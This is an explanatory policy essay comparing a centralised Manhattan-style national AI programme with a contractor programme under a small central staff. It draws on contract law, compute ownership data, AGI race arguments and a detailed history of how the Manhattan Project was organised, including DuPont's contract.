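# How to organise a national AI programme: one secret wartime-style project or many contractors under a small central staff

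## What a national AI programme is and the two ways to organise one

A national AI programme is a government-directed or government-funded effort to develop artificial intelligence (AI) or the means to build it. The term includes spending on data centres, chip factories or scientific datasets, even if the government never trains a model itself. It does not include regulation of private AI, such as a law requiring companies to test their models.

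There are two basic ways to organise a national AI programme. In a single project, one command makes the decisions, holds the key facilities and restricts what people may know, regardless of who employs the workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb in the Second World War, is the standard example. In a contractor programme, a small central staff of government employees sets the goals, chooses the firms and universities that will do the work, pays them and judges the results. The firms and universities keep their own management and staff, and usually their own facilities. Most real programmes fall somewhere between the two.

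The choice entered American politics in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas.

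Readers have interpreted the Commission's proposal differently. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, reduced the idea to three features: the US government starts the project, it pools private resources such as computing capacity, and spending on computing reaches a share of national income like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme at its peak. They left open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private firms. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, take “Manhattan Project” to mean a classified, military-run project aimed at one use, and they oppose it for those reasons. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the same recommendation as a state-led effort that coordinates private initiatives. People who agree that AI development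 should be “centralised” may therefore disagree about whether to set up a secret weapons laboratory or a coordinating office.

### Four questions behind "centralised"

It helps to split the word into four questions, which anyone can put to a programme separately.

Somebody has to set the programme's goal, rank the priorities, divide the money and drop the approaches that fail. A government can take this power without owning the companies that do the work. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law under which the president can compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. On a literal reading, the government could use the Act to monopolise the computing capacity that the largest training runs need. This would in practice end private training of the most capable models, although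 shareholders would still own the companies. That reading is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A national AI programme must settle who does the work and who owns the result. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) give three examples of how a government might organise the work. It could nationalise existing developers, build its own project or form a partnership with private firms. They also ask whether a national programme would contain one very large project or several distinct ones, and how a partnership might later turn into full nationalisation. Ownership is a separate question, because a state can pay for a model and let the developer keep it. Conversely, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the option of a single project whose models many companies may fine-tune (train further for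 particular uses) and then compete to sell.

A government can hide the existence of a national AI programme, or admit that it exists and hide its methods. It can also compartmentalise the programme, giving each worker only the information their task requires. Even a publicly announced programme can closely guard its valuable files. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project as potentially more secure than an allied public-private partnership, and the partnership as more secure than a company. It puts the national project first because of strict standards for personnel, buildings and computer systems, all of which a publicly known project could meet.

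Neither model's definition settles who may check a programme or stop it. Oversight is examination by people outside the programme's chain of command who can demand information. Control is the power to direct, redirect or stop the work and to decide how its results are used. An auditor may have oversight without control. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about the most centralised form of project, proposes a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new AI models. Forethought doubts that such checks would last once a project had become very powerful, but a planner can still write them in at the start. A contractor programme may have many independent contractors and still give no outsider the right to see the whole.

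The answers vary independently. The Manhattan Project was secret and under one command, but firms built it. Apollo was centrally directed and public, and firms built that too. Four large programmes of the past combine the answers in different ways:

| Programme | Dates | Central body | Who did the work | Secret or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Scientific Research and Development (US wartime research) | 1941–47 | A civilian office under the president | Universities and firms under contract | Mostly secret |
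| Manhattan Project (US atomic bomb) | 1942–46 | Army Corps of Engineers | Firms and universities, largely at government-owned sites | Secret |
| Polaris (US submarine-launched missile) | 1956–60, to the first patrol | Navy Special Projects Office | Firms, with navy and university laboratories | Existence public, technical details secret |
| Apollo (US Moon landings) | 1961–72 | NASA, the civilian space agency | Firms and universities, with NASA's own centres | Public |

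Firms did a large part of the work in all four, under both forms of organisation. A single project differs from a contractor programme in how much the centre decides for the contractors, whose sites they work on and what they are free to tell one another.

### Contracts, plants and the systems integrator

Both models rely on outside organisations, so both depend on how the state pays them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, has two broad families of contract. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the contractor is responsible for all costs and for any resulting profit or loss. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the contractor's costs. If it also pays a fee, the contract is commonly called cost-plus.

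Suppose a firm and a government agency expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a profit of $7 million, but the job ends up costing $120 million. Under a fixed-price contract of $107 million, the firm loses $13 million. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the agency pays $127 million and the firm still earns its $7 million. Under an incentive contract, the firm and the agency share the risk. If the firm agrees to bear a fifth of any overrun, its fee falls by $4 million to $3 million and the agency pays $123 million.

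A sensible firm asked for a fixed price on a machine that nobody knows how to build would either refuse or quote an enormous one. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts exist for such work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* lists research in which the required level of effort is unknown as a suitable use. According to the same subpart, these contracts give the contractor only a minimum incentive to control costs. The fee stays the same however much the firm spends. A fee set as a percentage of actual cost would be worse, because the firm would earn more by spending more, and the regulation forbids it.

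Because a cost-plus contract repays the contractor's costs, the government has to judge whether the contractor is spending well while the work is going on. It can't just wait to inspect what is delivered, as it could with a fixed-price contract. It therefore needs employees who understand the technology. The central staff can be small, but its members have to be good enough to argue with the contractor's engineers.

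Who owns the plant is a separate question from how the contractor is paid. In a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the state owns a factory or laboratory and a firm or university runs it. Several US national laboratories work this way. The Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, and a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle runs it. The state keeps the site and can replace the operator without rebuilding the laboratory.

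A national AI programme also needs a systems integrator, the body responsible for making parts built by different organisations work together. The integrator settles how the parts connect, tests them in combination and decides whose design has to change when they conflict. It may be a government office or a hired firm. In the Manhattan Project, according to CSIS, the Army Corps of Engineers brought together land purchases, industrial contracting, power, water and security across the project's sites. CSIS argues that the Army should take up an integrating role again for AI. One of the article's two writers is a serving general at Army headquarters, so the claim for the Army in particular deserves some caution. An AI programme does need integration, though, because chips, buildings, electricity supply, training software and safety tests come from different organisations, and a fault in one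 can leave the others idle.

### What frontier AI takes, and who holds it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It needs compute (the processing capacity on which models train and run), electric power, data and skilled researchers. Training produces model weights, the numbers the model has learned. In 2026 private companies hold most of these resources and weights, which is the largest practical difference between a national AI programme and an atomic bomb project in 1942.

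Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Berg and Ho estimate that annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US national income, a share worth about $122 billion today, and that NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Chessen and Martell give roughly 0.4% for both programmes, so the Apollo figure depends on what one counts. On Berg and Ho's numbers, $828 billion is nearly seven times the Manhattan Project's peak and more than three times Apollo's. This comparison somewhat overstates spending on AI, because Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX also builds rockets.

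Much of that money has already been spent. A Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) covers the same companies, but with Oracle in place of SpaceX. Their capital spending from January to September 2026 was $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. A government that enters now is one more large buyer of the same chips and electricity, although investors may lose patience with the private buyers.

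Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset behind the estimate does not cover every owner. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Google has the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

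The owners of the chips and the developers of the models are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates for December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. These estimates are uncertain, and the range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world total at only 10% to 15%, and the combined share of the five best-equipped developers at probably under half. A state that nationalised OpenAI would therefore acquire its staff, models and rental agreements, but would have to deal with the cloud companies to get the machines.

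More computing takes more electricity. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project with its chips in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027, more than New York City uses on average. The state can help here because it controls permits and land. CSIS mentions Oak Ridge, one of the original Manhattan Project sites, among the places the Department of Energy considers important for new AI data centres.

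Data is more evenly spread. Developers have trained their language models on vast amounts of text, but Chessen and Martell argue that AGI would also need data from machines acting in the physical world and records of how experts solve hard problems. They want a federal programme to collect this data. Governments already hold decades of scientific data. China-US Focus reports that the Genesis Mission, a US programme started by an executive order in November 2025, aims to combine such data with the computing power of the national laboratories.

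Researchers are harder to acquire than chips because they can resign. Many people with experience of training frontier models work for the developers, so a programme must hire them away, contract with their employers, or take over the companies and risk staff leaving. The inducements that Barnett and Scher suggest for bringing companies into a national project include payment, extra compute, help with security and appeals to patriotism, backed by legal compulsion.

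Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights. For those who do not, theft is the main worry, and in preventing it they may need the state more than the state needs them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined foreign government without government help.

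## Deciding whether the goal suits a single project

Before a government picks a structure, it has to decide what the programme must deliver and how to tell whether it has succeeded. The goal most closely tied to a single project is to build AGI before a rival country does. Two texts from 2024 make that case.

One is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The first of its 32 recommendations is a Manhattan-style race to AGI, with two practical steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI goods a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings that oblige American suppliers to fill certain government orders ahead of others. Neither step creates a secret laboratory or puts research under one command,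 and a contractor programme could use both. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission stressed partnership with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy.

The other text, *The Project*, is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He offers it mainly as a forecast that some form of government AGI project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would follow by 2030.

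The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has barely begun in early October 2026, so nobody can call it wrong yet. Official language has moved closer to his. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). But the leading developers are still rival companies, and private investors are paying for the chips. Aschenbrenner also expected companies worth $10 trillion by about now, whereas Nvidia was worth $5.5 trillion in September, according to La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* (2026). He allows that the project might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and on that reading a few large AI contracts would prove him right. The merger, the secure site and the vote in Congress are therefore better tests of the forecast.

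The case for a single project depends on four claims: that AGI can be defined as a target, that only money and command are missing, that reaching it first is decisive, and that private firms can't reach it safely or fast enough.

### AGI as a target

The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but also says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In diagnosing illness, a system that only matched an ordinary doctor would meet the first standard but not the second. This difference became a practical matter on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the model GPT-6 Astra and, as La Nación reports, welcomed his audience to the era of AGI. If Congress had set up the Commission's programme, its director would have had no agreed way to decide whether OpenAI had already reached the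 goal. The builders of the atomic bomb could show they had succeeded by exploding one, as they did in New Mexico in July 1945.

A defender could reply that a programme needs a test more than a definition. For example, it could aim for a system that does the work of AI researchers unaided, and set the trial tasks in advance. That would improve on the Commission's wording, but the government would then have to explain why it wanted that particular system.

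More fundamentally, Chessen and Martell object that AGI is likely to be a general-purpose technology, valuable in a great many fields, so a country would have to lead in many uses at once and no single device would mark the finish. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many critics of the comparison make the same objection. She answers that the differences can themselves be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the Manhattan Project, but not a reason to copy it.

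Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and that Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. He expects companies to develop civilian superintelligence once the most dangerous period is over. But AI companies already sell their models to the public, whereas Boeing had no 707s in service when it designed the bombers. A single project would therefore have to take over, freeze or work around products in daily use.

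### When a problem is ready for a mass effort

Money speeds up only some kinds of work. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, imagine the United States spending 40% of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932. The country would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into parts that separate teams could work on at the same time, such as enriching uranium, working the metals and shaping the explosive charges.

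Levin and Maas call this divisibility the problem's "surface area". When it is large, thousands of people can work in parallel, but when it is small, progress depends on a few exceptional people having a series of ideas, each building on the last. They say a field has reached the "runway" once adding resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the job within several years.

They saw three possibilities for AGI in 2020. They thought the field most likely still needed more basic research before it reached the runway, the stage at which a mass effort could finish the work. It might already have been there, if making existing models bigger was enough. Or there might never be a runway, because one cheap and unpredictable discovery would complete the work, in which case a mass effort would achieve very little.

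Planners can look for six signs:

- Researchers can list the sub-problems that remain.
- They can estimate how much performance a given amount of computing, data or time will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insight.
- Several approaches exist to each likely bottleneck, so that one failure does not stop everything.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed actors behave as if the goal were near. Laboratories seek vastly larger sums, for example, or governments turn nationalistic about AI research.

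The behaviour of informed actors has changed the most since 2020. Levin and Maas then saw it as significant that no AI laboratory had secured even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research. Five companies now plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in a single year. By the same reasoning, this suggests that some informed people think the runway is near. The spending is limited evidence, though, because data centres can pay for themselves with products that fall well short of AGI. Informed people can also be wrong. Levin and Maas give the example of Strategic Computing, a US military AI programme that began in 1983, which they regard as a sprint towards AGI that started far too early.

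The evidence on what more computing power achieves is mixed. Chessen and Martell accept that AI development currently follows scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. They still want public money for other technical approaches, in case the present one is not the best route. A planner can use a scaling law to forecast how well the next model will perform, but not to estimate how far away AGI is, because nobody has agreed what score would count as AGI.

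Even if the runway is real, a state would struggle to do what the theory asks of it. Levin and Maas picture a sprint with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, beyond the means of any private company. The five companies' plans average about $166 billion each. Ten times that is $1.7 trillion a year, or more than 5% of US national income, about 13 times the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. A programme that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share would have about $122 billion a year, less than the average of the five companies' plans. Lack of money is no longer the obstacle, so the case for a single project has to rest on command, particularly one authority's ability to combine chips and researchers that now belong to competitors.

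### What arriving first would bring

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, the Commission explains its urgency by arguing that whichever country secures a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. But the chapter also finds that the United States already leads in AI models, advanced chips and total computing capacity, and it got there without organising the work as a single project. The chapter lists the inefficiencies of a state-directed system among China's problems. Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), called the evidence for the race "threadbare".

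The US government estimates that the best Chinese models are nine months behind, La Nación reports. Whether that lead matters depends on how fast AI is advancing near the end of the race. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. At that speed, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress, and arriving first could be decisive.

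Without that acceleration the claim is much weaker. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that getting even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power depends on how widely a country spreads a technology through its economy. Even with the bomb, being first gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

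Acting on the premise is also risky. Levin and Maas warn that once a state believes it can sprint to AGI, it will reason that its rival can too, and may start at once even if it doubts that the field is ready. A publicly announced Manhattan Project could therefore help start the race it was meant to win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the story of a race with China while seeking military contracts and lighter regulation, and cites evidence that the story misrepresents China's priorities. The companies' interest is a good reason to ask for figures, though it doesn't make the story false. If automated research makes leads grow, the gap between the best models and those behind them should be widening.

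### What private firms cannot do

It is hard to argue that private firms are too slow. La Nación calculates that the AI industry spends as much every 19 days as the whole Manhattan Project cost, about $36 billion in today's money. The government was itself slow to start on the bomb, as Aschenbrenner himself recounts. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and in 1941 the responsible American committee ignored a British report for months, though it concluded that a bomb was inevitable. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) points out, however, that the government of the 1940s started and oversaw the work and understood the science. A government that took over frontier AI today would understand it less well than the people already developing it.

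Aschenbrenner has a better case on safety. A developer might want to give up part of its lead to make its systems safer, but it can't if its competitors press on. He thinks regulation would be too slow if the situation were changing every week. He admits he is not confident a government project would cope, only that it would do better than start-ups.

People inside the companies share some of this worry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a document titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to La Nación. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the government to build technical tools for slowing automated AI development, which suggests that they don't expect the companies to manage it alone. But a regulator could hold and use such tools without a state laboratory. When the heads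 of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, observers at once suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their market position, the economic historian Adam Tooze recalls in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), an Arabic version of his *Financial Times* column.

Aschenbrenner also wants a public chain of command, so that no chief executive alone controls such a powerful technology. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful here because the president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. A single project would move that concentration of power into the state rather than remove it. Gibbons also notes that a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas most of the harm she fears from AI would come after release, when people with bad intentions used the models.

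The history of electricity gives a further reason to doubt that the goal suits a single project. Armies can't fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet governments mostly buy all three from private producers. They can do this safely because electricity alone doesn't make a bomber, so the state guards the design of the aircraft and lets anyone study how a power station works. AI fits this pattern if a model needs secret data, special software and other equipment before an army can use it. It fits badly if the model can break into a power grid as soon as someone switches it on, because anyone who stole the weights would then have a working weapon, and guarding only the last steps of production would be too late.

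### Apollo as the alternative

If the United States must have a vast AI programme, Chessen and Martell would model it on Apollo, which was public and civilian. They want it to teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for safety research and new power stations. They fear that a secret military project would lose the public's trust, and cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but the public never stopped associating it with the bomb.

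They are also wrong to write that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed about 0.4% of US national income annually. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, gives 0.4% as the share in each programme's peak year. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo $19.4 billion over fourteen, which average roughly 0.2% and 0.16% of national income in those years. A planner who asked for 0.4% every year would therefore be requesting at least twice the average share of either programme. The peak figure for the Manhattan Project also needs some care, because the study dates that peak to 1946, after the war had ended, which looks doubtful.

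A larger problem with the Apollo comparison is that Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, had one goal and one customer. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who stress that neither project's success depended on "widespread adoption by individuals and firms". Chessen and Martell's programme would need that adoption to succeed.

A closer precedent is the energy research that the US government funded after the 1973 oil crisis. It had conflicting goals, including cleaner energy, more varied sources and commercial success, and its final customers were private. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cost $118 billion between 1974 and 2008, compared with $98 billion for Apollo, both in 2008 dollars, and observers have generally thought it less successful. Falling oil prices and a hostile administration also hurt it, so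 the conflicting goals were not the only cause. Apollo shows that a government can run a huge technical programme in the open, but it offers much less guidance on how to spread a technology through an economy.

### A test for any goal

A planner can ask four questions about any proposed goal. The table applies them to being the first to build AGI and to a more modest goal, securing frontier model weights against theft by a foreign state.

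| Question | Build AGI first | Secure the weights against state theft |
|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders tell when the programme had succeeded? | No. People disagree about what AGI is, and rivals may hide their progress | Largely. A skilled team can try to steal the weights |
| Can planners divide the remaining work into parts that money would speed up? | In part. Nobody knows what is left to discover | Yes. Vetting, buildings, networks and monitoring can advance together |
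| Can the programme succeed without wide adoption? | For military uses, perhaps. For economic leadership, no | Yes. A few developers and cloud companies have to adopt it |
| Would one command add something that the present holders lack? | Coordination between rivals, but not money | Yes. The state has intelligence on attackers and legal powers |

Four clear yes answers make a reasonable case for a single project. If planners can't yet divide the work, they should pay several teams to explore it, because a commander would have no defined tasks to assign. If success depends on wide adoption, the programme needs the firms that will sell and use the result, which favours a contractor programme. The goal "Build AGI first" has both problems, and it has no agreed end point. A government with that goal would do better to choose a narrower task whose completion it can test.

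Securing the weights comes much closer to passing, but the work never quite ends, because attackers improve and a theft may go unnoticed. The government would have to repeat its trial attacks every year and keep paying for the defences. The weights also sit in data centres that belong to several companies, though one command could set and enforce the rules at all of them without deciding what anyone trains.

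Keeping the staff may be the hardest part. Aschenbrenner expects security of this kind to require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed government-grade rooms and less freedom to leave. Researchers who dislike those terms can resign before the rules take effect, taking much of what they know with them.

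## Setting up a single wartime project: the Manhattan Project

By late 1942 the atomic bomb suited a single project, but the United States had taken three years to put the work under one commander. The government started with a committee, then gave contracts to universities, and brought in the Army only when it needed to build factories.

### From committees to a commander

In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee of civilians and military officers to study uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), he thought the country could not risk letting Hitler be the only leader with an atomic bomb. For the next two years the work was mostly university research. *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), the US government and chemical company DuPont's record of the background to their contract, describes part of it. Physicists at Columbia University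 were already at work by January 1939. In May 1941 a group at the University of California found that plutonium, a newly made element, might have military uses. That December the University of Chicago became the centre of an intensive plutonium programme.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's civilian office for wartime research, sponsored the Chicago programme. The engineer Vannevar Bush directed the office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, was his closest colleague on the bomb. They signed contracts with universities and mostly left the scientists where they were. But according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of 1945, Bush estimated that pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars and wanted the Army to take over once full-scale construction began.

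Roosevelt approved the transfer in June 1942, and on 13 August the Army Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan Engineer District to carry it out. The Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED* describes a troubled summer. The District's first head, Colonel James Marshall, knew nothing of nuclear physics and moved cautiously. The scientists wanted to buy an excellent site in Tennessee at once, but Marshall put off the purchase for further study. The scientists' committee and the Army shared authority, and nobody had the job of settling their disputes. The confusion also weakened the project's claim on scarce materials.

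On 17 September the Army gave the whole effort to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days, without any new physics or new scientists, he had acted to obtain the Tennessee site and secured a higher priority rating for materials.

Bush had meant to set up a supervising committee and let it choose the officer. But the Army named Groves before the committee existed, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to one of the project's plants. The Military Policy Committee was formed on 23 September, with Bush as chair and Conant as his alternate. An admiral and a general represented the Navy and the Army. *Book Summaries*, which condenses Groves's memoir, reports that Groves argued for three members instead of seven or nine because he could keep three people informed and readily get their advice.

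The committee answered to a group that included the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, and through them to Roosevelt. It worked quickly. Groves (1942), in *Military Policy Committee Meeting*, recorded six short decisions from 10 December. The committee told him to arrange for a gaseous diffusion plant of 4,600 units, which would separate the explosive form of uranium by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. It had not yet chosen a company to run the plant. It also decided to push ahead "full blast" with the Chicago method, which made plutonium in reactors, at an isolated site that nobody had yet selected.

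Five days later, Bush (1942) estimated in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that these two plants would cost $250 million to build. The project had received only $85 million, so he asked that the Chief of Engineers be allowed to sign contracts worth more than the money in hand. He also asked for at least $315 million more in 1943. Roosevelt approved $500 million before the end of the month, according to the Department of Energy.

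### Priority, labour and land

Building the plants required priority ratings as well as money, because American factories were already full of war orders. Bush warned that without the highest priorities nobody could predict when bomb production would begin, and that delays might make the project not worth continuing during the war. Groves threatened to take the matter to the president, and Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, immediately gave him the rating he wanted. *Book Summaries* reports that this removed the main priority problems for nearly a year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Big Science* (2014) identifies the rating as AAA. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants a similar modern rating, DX, for AI.

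Workers were scarce too. According to the Manhattan District's own history of its personnel, the public employment service sent applicants to the District before offering them any other job. The District also borrowed electricians from their employers for ninety days at a time. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission made other companies release theirs, over the protests of employers with urgent war work of their own. A priority rating doesn't increase the supply of steel or machinists, so a government that gives one to a national AI programme should know which other programmes will have to go without.

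The project's secrecy ruled out the public hearings that union disputes normally required, so the National Labor Relations Board agreed to suspend action on some unions' requests for elections. Officials persuaded other unions to withdraw their requests, and the Manhattan District set up its own grievance procedure.

Groves needed three main sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was for separating uranium. Planners first expected to put the plutonium reactors there as well, but *DuPont Joins the Team* gives three reasons they changed their minds: the site had too little room, it had too little electricity for another major plant, and it was uncomfortably close to the city of Knoxville if a reactor failed. The scientists wanted about 225 square miles, with the reactors at least a mile apart and towns and highways several miles beyond. The Army found the space at Hanford, in Washington state. Physicist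 Robert Oppenheimer and others suggested doing all research on the bomb's design in one isolated place, which led to the third site, Los Alamos in New Mexico.

### Who did the work

Groves owned the problem, but companies and universities did most of the work. The main ones divided it as follows:

| Organisation | Job | Place |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Designed, built and ran the full-scale plutonium reactors and separation plants | Hanford |
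| Kellex, an offshoot of M. W. Kellogg | Designed the gaseous diffusion plant | New York |
| J. A. Jones | Built the gaseous diffusion plant | Oak Ridge |
| Union Carbide | Ran the gaseous diffusion plant | Oak Ridge |
| Stone & Webster | Designed and built the electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium with magnets | Oak Ridge |
| Tennessee Eastman | Ran the electromagnetic plant | Oak Ridge |
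| University of Chicago | Did the reactor research and ran the pilot plutonium plant | Chicago and Oak Ridge |
| University of California | Ran the bomb laboratory | Los Alamos |

The government owned the three main sites and the plants on them. Some work stayed on private premises, such as DuPont's plant in New Jersey, which turned uranium ore into metal.

The District used four kinds of contract. Builders and plant operators got their costs plus a fixed fee. Universities got their costs plus an allowance for overheads. For jobs it could price in advance, the District paid a lump sum or a price per unit. Contractors kept their usual pay policies if they stayed within national wage controls, and when Tennessee Eastman brought a full pay scale from its other plants, most industrial contractors at Oak Ridge adopted it. But the District had to approve any pay it would reimburse, and salaries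 above $9,000 a year went to Groves and the under secretary of war for approval. Many scientists still asked for more than the District thought justified, and it paid because the project could not succeed without them.

Because each plant was divided among a designer, a builder and an operator, somebody had to coordinate them, and the Army placed officers beside the contractors to do this. The task was very large for the gaseous diffusion plant: the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) puts Kellex's staff at nearly 3,700 at its height. The Union Carbide subsidiary that bought uranium ore was on the 18th floor of the company's Manhattan headquarters, down the hall from the Army office that coordinated all the project's uranium supplies.

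### DuPont's contract

Groves wanted DuPont for the plutonium plants because it designed and built its own factories, which few chemical companies did. He involved the company gradually. In August and September 1942 DuPont lent engineers to Chicago, though the Army did not explain what their work was for. On 3 October it agreed to help design a plant for separating plutonium, still without knowing how the plutonium would be made. At the end of October, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, Groves told DuPont's managers that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

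DuPont sent a team to Chicago, which found serious difficulties but nothing that made the project impossible. The company thought that, even on favourable assumptions, regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. It also suggested that the government compare the plutonium process with its rivals before deciding. The government borrowed three DuPont employees for a five-member review committee. One of the other two members fell ill, so three of the four people who did the review were from DuPont. They advised the government to hire experienced operators and give them "full responsibility and corresponding authority". DuPont demanded the same for itself, but it was still trying to avoid the work, so it is hard to accuse the company of steering the work its way.

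Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December, and DuPont signed a letter contract on 21 December. The contract called for a plant to produce about a pound of plutonium a day. By September 1943, when construction was under way, physicists had made about four-millionths of a pound, or about 1/250,000 of the plant's planned daily output.

The government repaid all of DuPont's costs and, for purely legal reasons, added a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid that accusation again. Walter Carpenter, its wartime president, admitted in 1965 that giving up profit was "not entirely unselfish" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Walter S. Carpenter’s Interview*).

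The government also took on the risk, which mattered more to the company. DuPont would work from technical data that Chicago supplied, and the government accepted responsibility for the results. DuPont would lose nothing if the process failed, and the government would pay for the damage if a reactor released radiation over the surrounding country. Carpenter recalled that there were some 50,000 people on the Hanford site and plans to evacuate them by car. He thought that without this protection an accident could have wiped out the company.

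Ordinary insurance could not have covered this. In a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves explains that large insurers spread a risk among many other insurers, all of whom would have had to learn the secret. Insurers also could not have priced the risk, because nobody knew how likely an accident was or how long its effects might last. The government therefore gave DuPont control of a long-term fund for smaller claims, since radiation injuries could take years to appear, but kept the right to approve each payment. Roosevelt initialled a letter accepting the unusual risks on behalf of the United States.

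In return the government got all the patents, while DuPont took complete control of the design, construction and operation of the plants. The Chicago scientists took a subordinate role, which they resented at first. Groves welcomed the arrangement because it spared him from coordinating a joint venture between a university and a company.

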